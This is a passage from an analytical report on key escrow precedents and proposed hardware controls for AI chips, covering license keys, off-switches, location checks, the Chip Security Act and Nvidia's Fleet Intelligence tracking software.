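Defenders could reply that nobody was proposing a single store. Users would choose among competing government-certified agents, and designers could divide each key. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) catalogued many such designs. In one from Bankers Trust, a company registered its employees' encryption keys with commercial agents of its choice, and each agent held only part of each key.

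Having more agents reduces the worst possible loss, but it doesn't automatically reduce the average loss. Suppose *U* users divide themselves equally among *N* agents, and each agent has a probability *p* of losing its whole database in a given year. The expected number of users exposed is

$$N \times p \times \frac{U}{N} = pU$$

Dividing users among more escrow agents doesn't change the average number exposed each year if every agent has the same chance of a breach. With 100 million users and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a breach each year, one central agent would expose an average of 100,000 users a year, although it would probably go a decade without a breach. With 2,000 agents of 50,000 users each, the average would be the same, but at least one agent would be breached in about 86% of years if the breaches were independent. If many agents ran the same faulty software, a thief might get into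 all of them.

Distributing the keys therefore lowers the average loss only if it makes each agent less likely to suffer a breach. Breaches might become less likely because a smaller database attracts fewer thieves, or more likely because each agent would have less money for security. The National Research Council concluded that the net effect depends heavily on the circumstances. Certification could help by setting a minimum standard for every agent, although the 1995 draft left much of that standard undefined.

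Splitting each key offers stronger protection because a thief must rob several agents to get anything. Abelson and colleagues replied that this would at least double the agents' costs, and that both the finished key and the machinery for assembling it would give thieves new targets. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues also argued that the demand for rapid access would make splitting keys or storing them offline impractical. Splitting is still possible because computers can combine parts quickly, but the parts must stay readily accessible, which removes some of the benefit.

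Another proposal, partial key escrow, would make mass theft slow even if every agent were corrupt. Agents hold most of each key and must find the rest by trial and error. With a 256-bit key, for example, they might hold 216 bits and search for the other 40, which means up to about a trillion attempts per user. Some versions let a dishonest agent do much of the searching in advance. Denning describes a design by the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser that prevents this by withholding information needed for the search until enough agents have pooled their parts.

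If each search took one machine an hour, police could still meet a two-hour deadline, but a thief with the records of 100 million users would need about 11,400 machine-years to recover all their keys. This largely addresses the fear of wholesale theft. It protects a bank or a government minister much less, because a thief would readily spend an hour recovering one of their keys. The delay also shrinks as computers get faster, which matters because the agents may have to keep the records for years.

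The government never tried these ideas at the scale it had planned. An advisory committee was still drafting a federal standard, *Requirements for Key Recovery Products* (1998), several years after the first export proposal. According to Abelson and colleagues (2015), the government abandoned the effort in 2000 under pressure from industry and some of its allies.

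## The case for license keys in AI chips

Export controls let a government refuse a permit to ship AI chips to a particular buyer, but give it much less power over the chips after they arrive. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these controls depend on officials being able to check who ends up with a chip and detect smuggling through third countries, but don't provide either ability. Supporters of chip licensing want each chip to need renewed permission for as long as it is in use.

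License keys would make theft and smuggling much less rewarding. A smuggler could keep the chips running only by lying to the regulator about where they were. Petrie suggests that inspectors could visit data centers unannounced, and the regulator could stop licensing any chips they found missing.

Licensing would also let a regulator halt AI work in an emergency without first having to find every chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can develop biological weapons.

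O'Gara and colleagues argue that chips are a good place to apply controls because, unlike data and algorithms, they can't be copied and sent around the world. A few companies make them, and high-end AI chips for data centers were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could leave nearly all other electronics alone. A license in each chip would still apply if developers spread their work over many sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, which makes it harder to regulate AI by monitoring large data centers. However, chips already sold without a licensing mechanism would remain outside the system unless their owners installed an update.

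Chip makers might benefit too. Petrie thinks governments could let them sell licensed chips to customers whom export rules now exclude. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls, but that it could at least make governments less likely to extend those controls to more countries.

### The first proposals and a commercial precedent

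Two reports published in January 2024 set out the general idea: *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Petrie credits both with proposing it, under the name "offline licensing." The chip checks the license itself, so it doesn't need a permanent connection to the issuing authority.

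Kulp and colleagues divided a licensing system into licenses, meters and throttling actions, as O'Gara and colleagues explain. The meter measures the chip's work. It could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory, and modern AI chips already track many of these. The throttling action takes effect when the chip has no valid license. It could stop the chip completely, but in the RAND version, according to Ansari, the chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so a job that normally took a day would take more than three months.

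The closest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which sold customers licenses to unlock some functions of Intel chips. O'Gara and colleagues described it in 2025 as already deployed. It shows that a manufacturer can sell chips that check for a license before providing a function. It is weaker evidence that the check would withstand a determined attack, because an Intel customer who defeated it would save only a fee, while someone who defeated licensing on AI chips could gain the use of thousands of processors they could not legally buy.

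According to Ansari, Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Manufacturers would meanwhile keep producing chips without the mechanism, which is why O'Gara and colleagues especially value approaches that can be added to existing chips.

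### The firmware design, step by step

Petrie's 2024 design is meant to avoid most of this delay by delivering the simplest possible licensing system as a firmware update. Petrie estimated that it would take about three months to build a proof of concept and six months to build a sturdier version, and that chips could be using it within a year. He thought the changes would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

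The license is a small file with three fields and a signature. The device ID identifies the one chip that may use it. The license ID is a serial number, and the allowance is a number of clock cycles, the regular electronic ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a license that passes four tests:

$$d = d_{\text{chip}}, \qquad i > i_{\text{last}}, \qquad a > 0, \qquad \text{Verify}(K_{\text{reg}}, (d, i, a), s) = \text{valid}$$

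Here *d*, *i* and *a* are the device ID, license ID and allowance in the file, and *s* is the signature. The chip compares *d* with its own device ID, $d_{\text{chip}}$, and *i* with the highest license ID it has used, $i_{\text{last}}$. $K_{\text{reg}}$ is the regulator's public key.

If the license passes, the chip permanently records the license ID, adds the allowance to its meter and begins work. The meter falls by one with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If it doesn't find one, it reports an error and computes nothing until its owner supplies one.

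Suppose chip 4821 has already used license 16, and its owner receives license 17, which allows $10^{15}$ cycles. If the owner copies the license file to chip 4822, the device IDs won't match. If the owner loads it into chip 4821 a second time, the chip will reject it because 17 is no longer higher than the last license ID it used. And if the owner changes the allowance to $10^{18}$, the signature will no longer match the file.

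Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because they are the closest measure of how long someone has used a chip, and every AI chip can count them. Many chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. Other meters would allow finer control, such as limiting only the arithmetic used in training, but Petrie just wanted to turn chips on or off.

### How long a license lasts

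The allowance of $10^{15}$ cycles comes from Petrie's own example. He doesn't give a clock speed, but if the chip runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, a plausible figure for an AI chip, the license lasts about a week:

$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{cycles}}{1.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{cycles per second}} \approx 667{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 7.7\ \text{days}$$

At 2 billion cycles per second, the license would last 5.8 days. An owner could make it last longer by slowing the chip down, but the chip would do no more work in total.

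The length of a license also determines how fast a regulator could stop the chips. If the regulator stopped issuing licenses and no chip had any spares, chips that had renewed at different times would halt over the next 7.7 days, about half of them within four. But Petrie would ideally let each chip store several licenses, so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt its work. A chip with four spare licenses could run for another month. To discourage stockpiling, the regulator could require a signed statement from the chip that it had used its earlier licenses before the regulator issued more.

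The chip's memory also limits how often a regulator can issue licenses. To stop owners from reusing licenses, the chip has to record the last license ID somewhere they can't alter. Petrie suggests tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, though a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licenses lasting about 18 days each. The regulator could issue fewer, longer licenses, but an emergency halt would then take longer.

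Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a request containing a random number each time it started, and accept only a signed reply to that request. Old replies wouldn't work, so the chip wouldn't need to record which licenses it had used, but it would have to contact the regulator more often.

Legitimate owners would also lose the unused balance of a license when they switched a chip off. Saving the balance would require memory that only the chip could overwrite, or an owner could copy a full balance and restore it after using it up.

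### The two keys behind the firmware design

Because the chip maker signs the firmware that checks licenses, the scheme depends on the maker's private key as well as the regulator's. Someone with the maker's key could sign new firmware that replaced the regulator's public key or skipped the license check.

Petrie recognizes that an attacker might steal the maker's key, or persuade an employee to add a hidden weakness to an official release. Mistakes could do similar damage. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, and this number can only go up. If the maker releases a faulty version and then a corrected one, a chip will still accept the faulty one until its owner raises the minimum.

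Petrie would separate approving licenses from delivering them. Chip makers might refuse too few applications for fear of bad publicity, so he would have a regulator review applications and sign the licenses. The makers could then distribute them from their existing servers. The servers would need only the signed licenses, so an intruder could delay or delete them but couldn't create new ones.

The owner of chips with no network connection could collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator, even by email. This is less intrusive than giving the regulator remote access to the chips, though the regulator would still learn who owned them and might ask where they were and what they were for.

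### Thousands of security blocks on each chip

Petrie accepts that his firmware design is vulnerable to someone who can physically alter the chip. The license check happens in one place, so an attacker who disables it unlocks the whole chip. His 2025 design adds thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block performs its own license check and controls an essential operation. For example, a block might send data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the block stopped working, the chip would misroute data and produce wrong results.

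Each block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie describes the renewal process as follows:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip passes it out to the owner, who forwards it to the license authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that nonce and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
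4. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block authorizes, and at zero the block stops performing its part of the chip's work.

The random number replaces the list of used licenses in the firmware design. An owner who saved an old license could reuse it only if the block generated the same number again. Petrie puts the chance of a new number matching any earlier approved license at about 1 in $10^{25}$, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. But his assumptions (a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years) give 3.65 trillion, which makes the chance smaller. They also imply that the authority would issue 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second.

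The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors each, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Having so many blocks makes physical attacks much harder. One common technique disturbs a circuit's voltage at the right moment so that it skips a check. Suppose this worked on any one block 99% of the time, and the attacker had to defeat all 1,000 blocks on a chip. If the attempts were independent, the chance of defeating them all would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, even by a secret billion-dollar project, so an attack that unlocked an occasional chip would be tolerable.

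This redundancy doesn't protect against theft of the license authority's private key, because every block will accept a license signed with it. Petrie mentions dividing the key among several parties and giving different batches of chips different keys. The design does seem to prevent someone with the firmware-signing key from bypassing licensing, since the blocks check signatures in hardware and don't rely on anything outside themselves. Anyone relying on the system would instead have to trust the people who designed and manufactured the circuits. Petrie recommends auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

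He also suggests including other kinds of blocks in case someone breaks the signature method, perhaps with a quantum computer. One kind shares a 256-bit secret key with the authority. Another uses no cipher. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authority must supply 50 of them, chosen at random, for each license. After five years of monthly licenses, an eavesdropper who had seen every reply might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. At one guess a second, trying all $2^{25}$ possibilities would take about a year.

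Unlike the signature-based blocks, both of these alternatives require the authority to keep a copy of every chip's secrets, in a database much like Clipper's. The database would unlock chips instead of conversations, but it would still be valuable to thieves.

### Withholding renewal and sending a command

In Petrie's 2025 paper, the authority stops a chip by declining to renew its license, not by sending it an "off" signal. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, after devices that stop a machine when the operator lets go. He chose it because a signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

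A chip could instead be built to run until it received a signed command to stop. Its owner would never have to renew a license, but a smuggler could defeat the design by blocking the command, perhaps just by unplugging a cable. Blocking messages to a chip that needs renewals would only make it stop sooner. A private key that signs stop commands could also be used to shut down every connected chip at once, whereas one that signs renewals can only keep chips running.

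People often use the same terms for disabling a chip by command and disabling it by withholding license renewal. Ansari lists "remote disablement" separately from embedded off-switches, but the version he describes also works by withholding renewal. He mentions other designs that need no command either. One chip would disable itself if it couldn't verify its location, and another would permanently blow its own fuses if it detected tampering.

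A renewal system has to tolerate ordinary failures, or a broken cable could stop a data center. Petrie would make licenses last for days, so that owners had time to get renewals another way, such as by satellite link or on a storage drive carried by hand. Like spare licenses in the firmware design, a longer license period protects owners from interruptions but makes an emergency halt slower.

### How close the technology is

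Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, using published research up to early 2026. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that nobody has shown a clear way to build it. His ratings for mechanisms related to licensing are:

| Mechanism | Rating |
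|---|---|
| Licensing rules that rely on companies' reports | Currently deployable |
| Attestation and license checks built on security features already on sale | Near-term |
| The same checks, made strong enough to resist a hostile government | Requires R&D |
| Licenses enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

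These ratings don't necessarily contradict Petrie's estimate that firmware could be ready within a year. His 2024 design would use existing security features and accept some risk of physical attack, which puts it closest to the near-term category. The ratings depend on published research, so they would not reflect a prototype that a chip company had kept private. Still, Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and Petrie's schedule remains untested.

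Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough for a security block, because experience with smartcards suggests that protection against physical attacks takes extra circuitry. Part of this concern is about attackers who discover a secret by measuring a chip's power use, but Petrie's main design has no secret in the chip. Protection against voltage attacks would still need extra circuitry. Even if each block needed five times as many transistors, though, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of an H100's total. It may be harder to fit them into the layout without slowing the chip or introducing faults, and Petrie acknowledges that a faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's work.

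O'Gara and colleagues list several open research questions, including whether secure boot is strong enough for licensing. Chip security features have mostly protected users from outsiders, but here the user might be the attacker and could have the chip in a laboratory for months. They also ask how to verify licenses on hundreds of thousands of chips, what to measure, and how much work each license should allow. They consider who issues the licenses a mainly political question, although engineers could make it possible for several countries to issue them jointly.

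Ansari thinks a system can be useful even if it can be defeated. It can deter companies and criminal groups if breaking it costs them more than complying. A government with advanced laboratories could probably break into individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find the evidence. He considers a hidden change during design or manufacture more serious because it could affect an entire production run.

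### Representative Foster's plans

The idea has had some support in Congress. In 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he was preparing a bill under which regulators would write rules for tracking chips after their sale and for preventing them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The license would be a government export permit, so a chip would presumably need some digital proof that a permit covered it. Foster said the technology for tracking was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

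The Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers from both parties introduced on May 15, 2025, focused on tracking, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The news site Infobae notes that the act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not deactivate it.

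Foster returned to licensing in November 2026, when he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). The bill would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips, and each chip's license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Foster also said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements, which its trade association had called "potentially infeasible." Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said its representatives had put nothing in writing. Even if his account is right, the company was discussing tracking, which is easier than preventing a chip from working.

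Neither Newsroom America nor Infobae mentions licenses that expire or need renewal. If Foster's bill required only a check when a chip connected, it might keep people from using smuggled chips, but it would not let regulators halt chips that were already running.

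## The case against a power to disable chips

In August 2025, more than a year before Foster announced his stricter licensing bill, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected the idea of chips that an outsider could turn off. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, made the case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber was therefore assuring Beijing that Nvidia's chips had no kill switch while urging Washington not to require one.

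### One key, many stopped chips

Reber argues that a kill switch built into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." His main objection is that it creates a single point of failure. A well-designed system has several layers of protection, so an intruder who gets through one still can't shut everything down.

Suppose a hospital group rents computing from two companies so that each can back up the other. An attacker who wanted to stop both would normally have to break into both. But if a stop command signed with one government key worked on every chip, a thief with that key could stop both companies' chips at once, leaving the hospitals without a backup. A hostile government could also steal the key and keep it to use in a crisis.

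Reber also objects that a control wired into a chip is permanent and that the owner can't control it. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. He contrasts it with the software for remotely erasing a lost phone, which is optional and under the user's control.

These objections apply most strongly to chips that obey a stop command. An attacker trying to stop chips built to Petrie's designs would have to cut off new licenses until the owners' existing ones ran out. The objection about permanence applies more to Petrie's 2025 design, which builds the authority's public key into the circuits, than to his firmware design, which the manufacturer could change with an update.

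Reber's demand for user consent is harder to reconcile with any form of enforcement. A public licensing law wouldn't be a secret backdoor, but it would deliberately give owners no right to refuse, because a smuggler would switch off an optional control.

He also overstates the range of machines that most licensing proposals would put at risk. His examples of machines with Nvidia chips include medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles, but the proposals mainly concern high-end chips in data centers. If those chips were disabled, a hospital's scanner would probably keep working, though the hospital might lose computing power it rents from a data center.

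Nvidia's chips already have a single point of failure, the key that signs their firmware. Someone who stole it could presumably sign firmware that stopped the chips from working. Thieves have taken software-signing certificates from Nvidia, although those were not the firmware key. The thief would still have to get the false firmware installed on each machine. A stop command would be more dangerous because its designers would want it to reach every chip quickly.

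### Clipper as a precedent

Reber calls Clipper a policy and technical failure. He says that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, that the system created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and that government access made users trust it less.

The first claim is misleading, because the best-known flaw, which Blaze found, only helped users evade wiretaps. The second describes the design fairly, since every chip's keys passed through the escrow agents and the programming room. But no theft of those keys is publicly known, and the system was too small and short-lived to show how often one would happen. The third has the most support, because nearly everyone who commented on the standard opposed it.

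Clipper is therefore better evidence that customers avoid products with built-in government access than that attackers will steal the keys.

### The industry association's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, opposed even the Chip Security Act, which concerns chip location. On March 3, 2026, its president, John Neuffer, said members could not support "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms that were new, untested and potentially infeasible. He also warned that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked Congress to fully review technical feasibility before legislating, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

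Nvidia and the association both have money at stake. Isaacs (2025), the association's vice president for government affairs, told senators that it represented 99% of the US chip industry by revenue. Its members could face compliance costs and lose foreign customers who distrust chips that report their location. Transformer attributes Nvidia's resistance to a fear of losing customers. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months ending in October 2026. Better tracking might also cost chip makers some sales that now go to smugglers.

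Their arguments could still be right. The claim that tracking may be infeasible is considerably weaker now that researchers have demonstrated a simple version on Nvidia's H100 and Nvidia has since released its own tracking software. It is fairer to call tracking "untested", because there is still little public evidence of how well it works against someone determined to defeat it.

The warning about trust is plausible too. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors. Whether customers would leave depends on what else they could buy, and Transformer judged Chinese competitors far behind in quality and scale in 2025.

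### Timing a signed reply

The middle position is to check where chips are without being able to disable them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to do this with landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A server sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with its unique private key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

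No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay puts a limit on the distance. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the time for the round trip, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives its reply after 5 milliseconds:

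$$d_{\max} = \frac{200{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times 0.005\ \text{s}}{2} = 500\ \text{km}$$

Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold restricted Nvidia chips, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal would take at least 26 milliseconds to make the round trip through fiber, or 17 at the speed of light in empty space, so the chip that replied in 5 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because busy equipment and indirect cable routes add delay. A chip 50 km from a landmark server might take 30 milliseconds to reply over a poor connection. If officials set the limit at 30 milliseconds to avoid falsely accusing that chip's owner, a smuggler in Shenzhen could lease a direct fiber line, and the smuggled chip might then reply within the limit. More landmark servers near data centers would allow stricter limits.

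O'Gara and colleagues suggest estimating a chip's position by combining delays from several servers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the estimate is usually precise only to the level of a country. That is often enough for export controls, and it gives the owner some privacy. A chip could even delay its replies deliberately, so that they revealed only that it was somewhere in the permitted region.

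The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They think the method could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years.

The checks work only once a chip is installed and connected to the internet, so they can't track it during shipping. A smuggler could also leave the chip offline. The missed checks might prompt an investigation, but the chip would keep working, whereas a chip that needed licenses would eventually stop. Tracking should deter a cloud company that wants to keep buying chips, but it is a weaker deterrent for a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers often operate this way.

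### What an attacker could still target

Location checks would not require a key that stops chips, but they would still depend on several concentrated targets:

- **Landmark servers.** Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who controls a server can falsify its measurements, making a distant chip appear close. The estimated network of 100 to 500 servers would limit the damage from one break-in, unless the servers shared a weakness or sent their results to one vulnerable system.
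- **Records of chips.** Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry that assigns each chip to a location. A thief who copied it would learn who owned large amounts of computing power and where they kept it, which could help a spy or saboteur. An intruder who could edit it might hide a diversion by changing a chip's authorized location.
- **The maker's attestation root.** This root key vouches for the identity keys inside the chips. Someone who stole it could certify a false identity key, then use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. A registry that stored each chip's original public key could catch the substitution, provided that the attacker hadn't changed the registry as well.

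Extracting identity keys from the chips themselves would be slower, because an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that stronger physical protection for these keys would make location checks much more trustworthy.

If all of these protections failed, the government could lose track of smuggled chips and customers could lose sensitive information, but legitimate data centers would keep running. This is the main security advantage of location checks over a power to disable chips.

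### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. This need not be part of the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options, from which the department could choose. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised version in June as an addition to the House defense bill. It lists:

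1. periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
2. periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that no chips are missing;
3. location checks through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware; and
4. other methods that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

Only the third requires landmark servers. Much of the industry association's objection to on-chip mechanisms therefore doesn't apply to this version. Audits avoid the need for a central signing key, but people can fake what the auditors see. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling equipment to China. The men allegedly put labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to fool inspectors. Rehman adds that "periodic"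 inspections need not be random, so owners might have time to prepare.

The act is meant to locate chips, not disable them. Huizenga's version says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that restricts a chip to a particular area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. But it preserves Commerce's other export-control powers, so it doesn't clearly prevent the department from trying to require such features under a different law.

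Both versions would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. Rehman thinks this should be mandatory because it would help with enforcement and with verifying future treaties. A foreign intelligence service might also want to steal this record.

The June version is weaker in some respects. The March text would have required companies to report when a security mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, but the June text says only that Commerce's rule "may" require this. The government's workload looks small. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would add work for the equivalent of 10 full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

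By November the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. Eastland's sources said the act had changed little in the negotiations, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Congress has passed the defense package every year for half a century.

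### Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the act, Nvidia was developing its own tracking software. TRT World reports that by December 2025 the company was demonstrating it privately and planned to offer it as an optional update. The software would estimate a chip's location partly from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software could monitor chips but not disable them. He expected it to do little against smuggling, since data center operators could decline to use it.

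Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. A small program that customers install on their servers sends information about their chips to a cloud service that Nvidia manages (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia published the program's code so that outsiders could inspect it, but this doesn't protect the information once it reaches Nvidia. An intruder in the cloud service might be able to see information about many customers' chips at once.

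Enrollment in the software became mandatory that November for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to chips. Enrollment remained optional for others, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

The wider requirement Nvidia announced on November 30 applies to some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, they would use the software to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they had and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. More than 100,000 processors are already covered, but TecnoAndroid points out that this number doesn't show how well the software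 detects diversion.

The requirement is consistent with Reber's opposition to kill switches, since the software can't stop a chip. It fits less well with his praise for optional tools that users control, because the providers it covers can no longer freely decline. It is unclear how strictly Nvidia will apply the requirement. The company gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits. It also has not disclosed any penalties for providers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

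## What an attacker gains from each kind of key

The harm from a theft depends heavily on which secret the thief takes. An intruder in Nvidia's monitoring service might learn where thousands of chips are but couldn't use the service to stop them. Stealing the key that signs chip licenses would let someone run smuggled chips, though not read anyone's data. The table compares five concentrated targets in their simplest form, with one key or one store serving every device.

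| Target | What theft yields | Does it expose past data? | Who would notice? | Effect of destruction or outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow database | The ability to decrypt the calls or files of every user in it | Yes, everything the thief has recorded or can copy | Possibly nobody, because users' devices behave normally | Investigators lose access; users' encryption still works |
| License-signing key | Unlimited licenses for any chip | No | The authority, if it finds chips running on licenses it never issued | Chips stop as their licenses run out |
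| Remote-disable key | The ability to stop every chip that the command reaches | No | Owners, once the thief uses it | The authority can't stop chips; chips keep running |
| Firmware-signing key | The ability to sign malicious software that chips accept | Not directly, though the software could copy data still on the machine | The maker or an owner, if either spots a release the maker never issued | No new updates; chips keep running |
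| Store of chip identities and locations | A list of who has which chips, where, and in what condition | Past locations and maintenance records, but not what the chips computed | The operator, if it detects the break-in | Officials lose track of chips; chips keep running |

### Reading messages and running chips

Suppose a spy agency recorded a ministry's Clipper calls from 1994 to 1997, then stole the escrowed unit keys and the family key in late 1998, after the NSA had published the cipher. The agency could decrypt all four years of calls. Replacing the telephones wouldn't protect those recordings, some of which might contain secrets that stay sensitive for decades, such as informants' names.

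According to Petrie, an attacker who steals a license key could issue unlimited valid licenses and completely bypass the off-switch. A smuggler could then keep thousands of chips running. The key wouldn't decrypt any recordings, because a license doesn't encrypt anything, and it wouldn't make the models and data in other companies' data centers any easier to steal.

If the key were stolen, the affected chips could run without a license, much as all AI chips can today. The result would be worse if governments had relaxed export rules for licensed chips, as Petrie suggests they might. A foreign company that bought 50,000 chips on those terms and then obtained the key could run all of them without a license, even though it could not otherwise have bought them legally.

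Some designs would give a thief more. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting a second, secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. This processor would enforce whatever rules its firmware contained, such as a limit on the size of a training run. To do that, it would have access to everything entering or leaving the chip.

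Someone with enough keys to approve new firmware could presumably sign a version that copied a company's models, but would still have to get it installed and get the data out. Petrie and colleagues would make that harder by publishing the code, so that owners could compile updates themselves, and by letting owners review whatever the processor sent. Even so, a key that can change the rules in such a system is more like a firmware-signing key than like a key that signs only licenses.

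### Noticing a theft

Copying a key leaves the original in place, so its owner usually learns of the theft from traces of the break-in or from what the thief does next. An eavesdropper with escrowed keys doesn't have to do anything the victims could see.

Forged licenses can leave more evidence. In the firmware design of Petrie (2024), each chip stores a license number that a regulator could compare with its own records. If the regulator's latest license for a chip was number 17 and the chip has stored number 40, someone has forged licenses. This check would mainly catch owners who still dealt with the regulator, since a smuggler would never send in the chip's number. Petrie's 2025 design uses random numbers instead of serial numbers, so it wouldn't allow this check, although he suggests that later versions could keep a tamper-resistant log.

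A thief who used a disable key would reveal the theft immediately, but one who saved it for a crisis could go undetected for years. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported Nvidia's warning that kill switches would give hackers a way into the chip. A key that signs only stop commands wouldn't do that, but a flaw in the software that receives the commands could, and a remote kill switch is useful only if outsiders can reach that software.

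A store of chip locations may also hold much other information about the chips. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence also collects power use, temperatures, errors and how busy the chips are, and checks whether their firmware is up to date. A thief could look for sites with outdated firmware, or infer from a jump in power use that a company had begun a large training run. The store might also locate chips more precisely than the signals used to check their positions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says timing a chip's replies is accurate to about 50 miles, while a list of customers' sites could identify the building.

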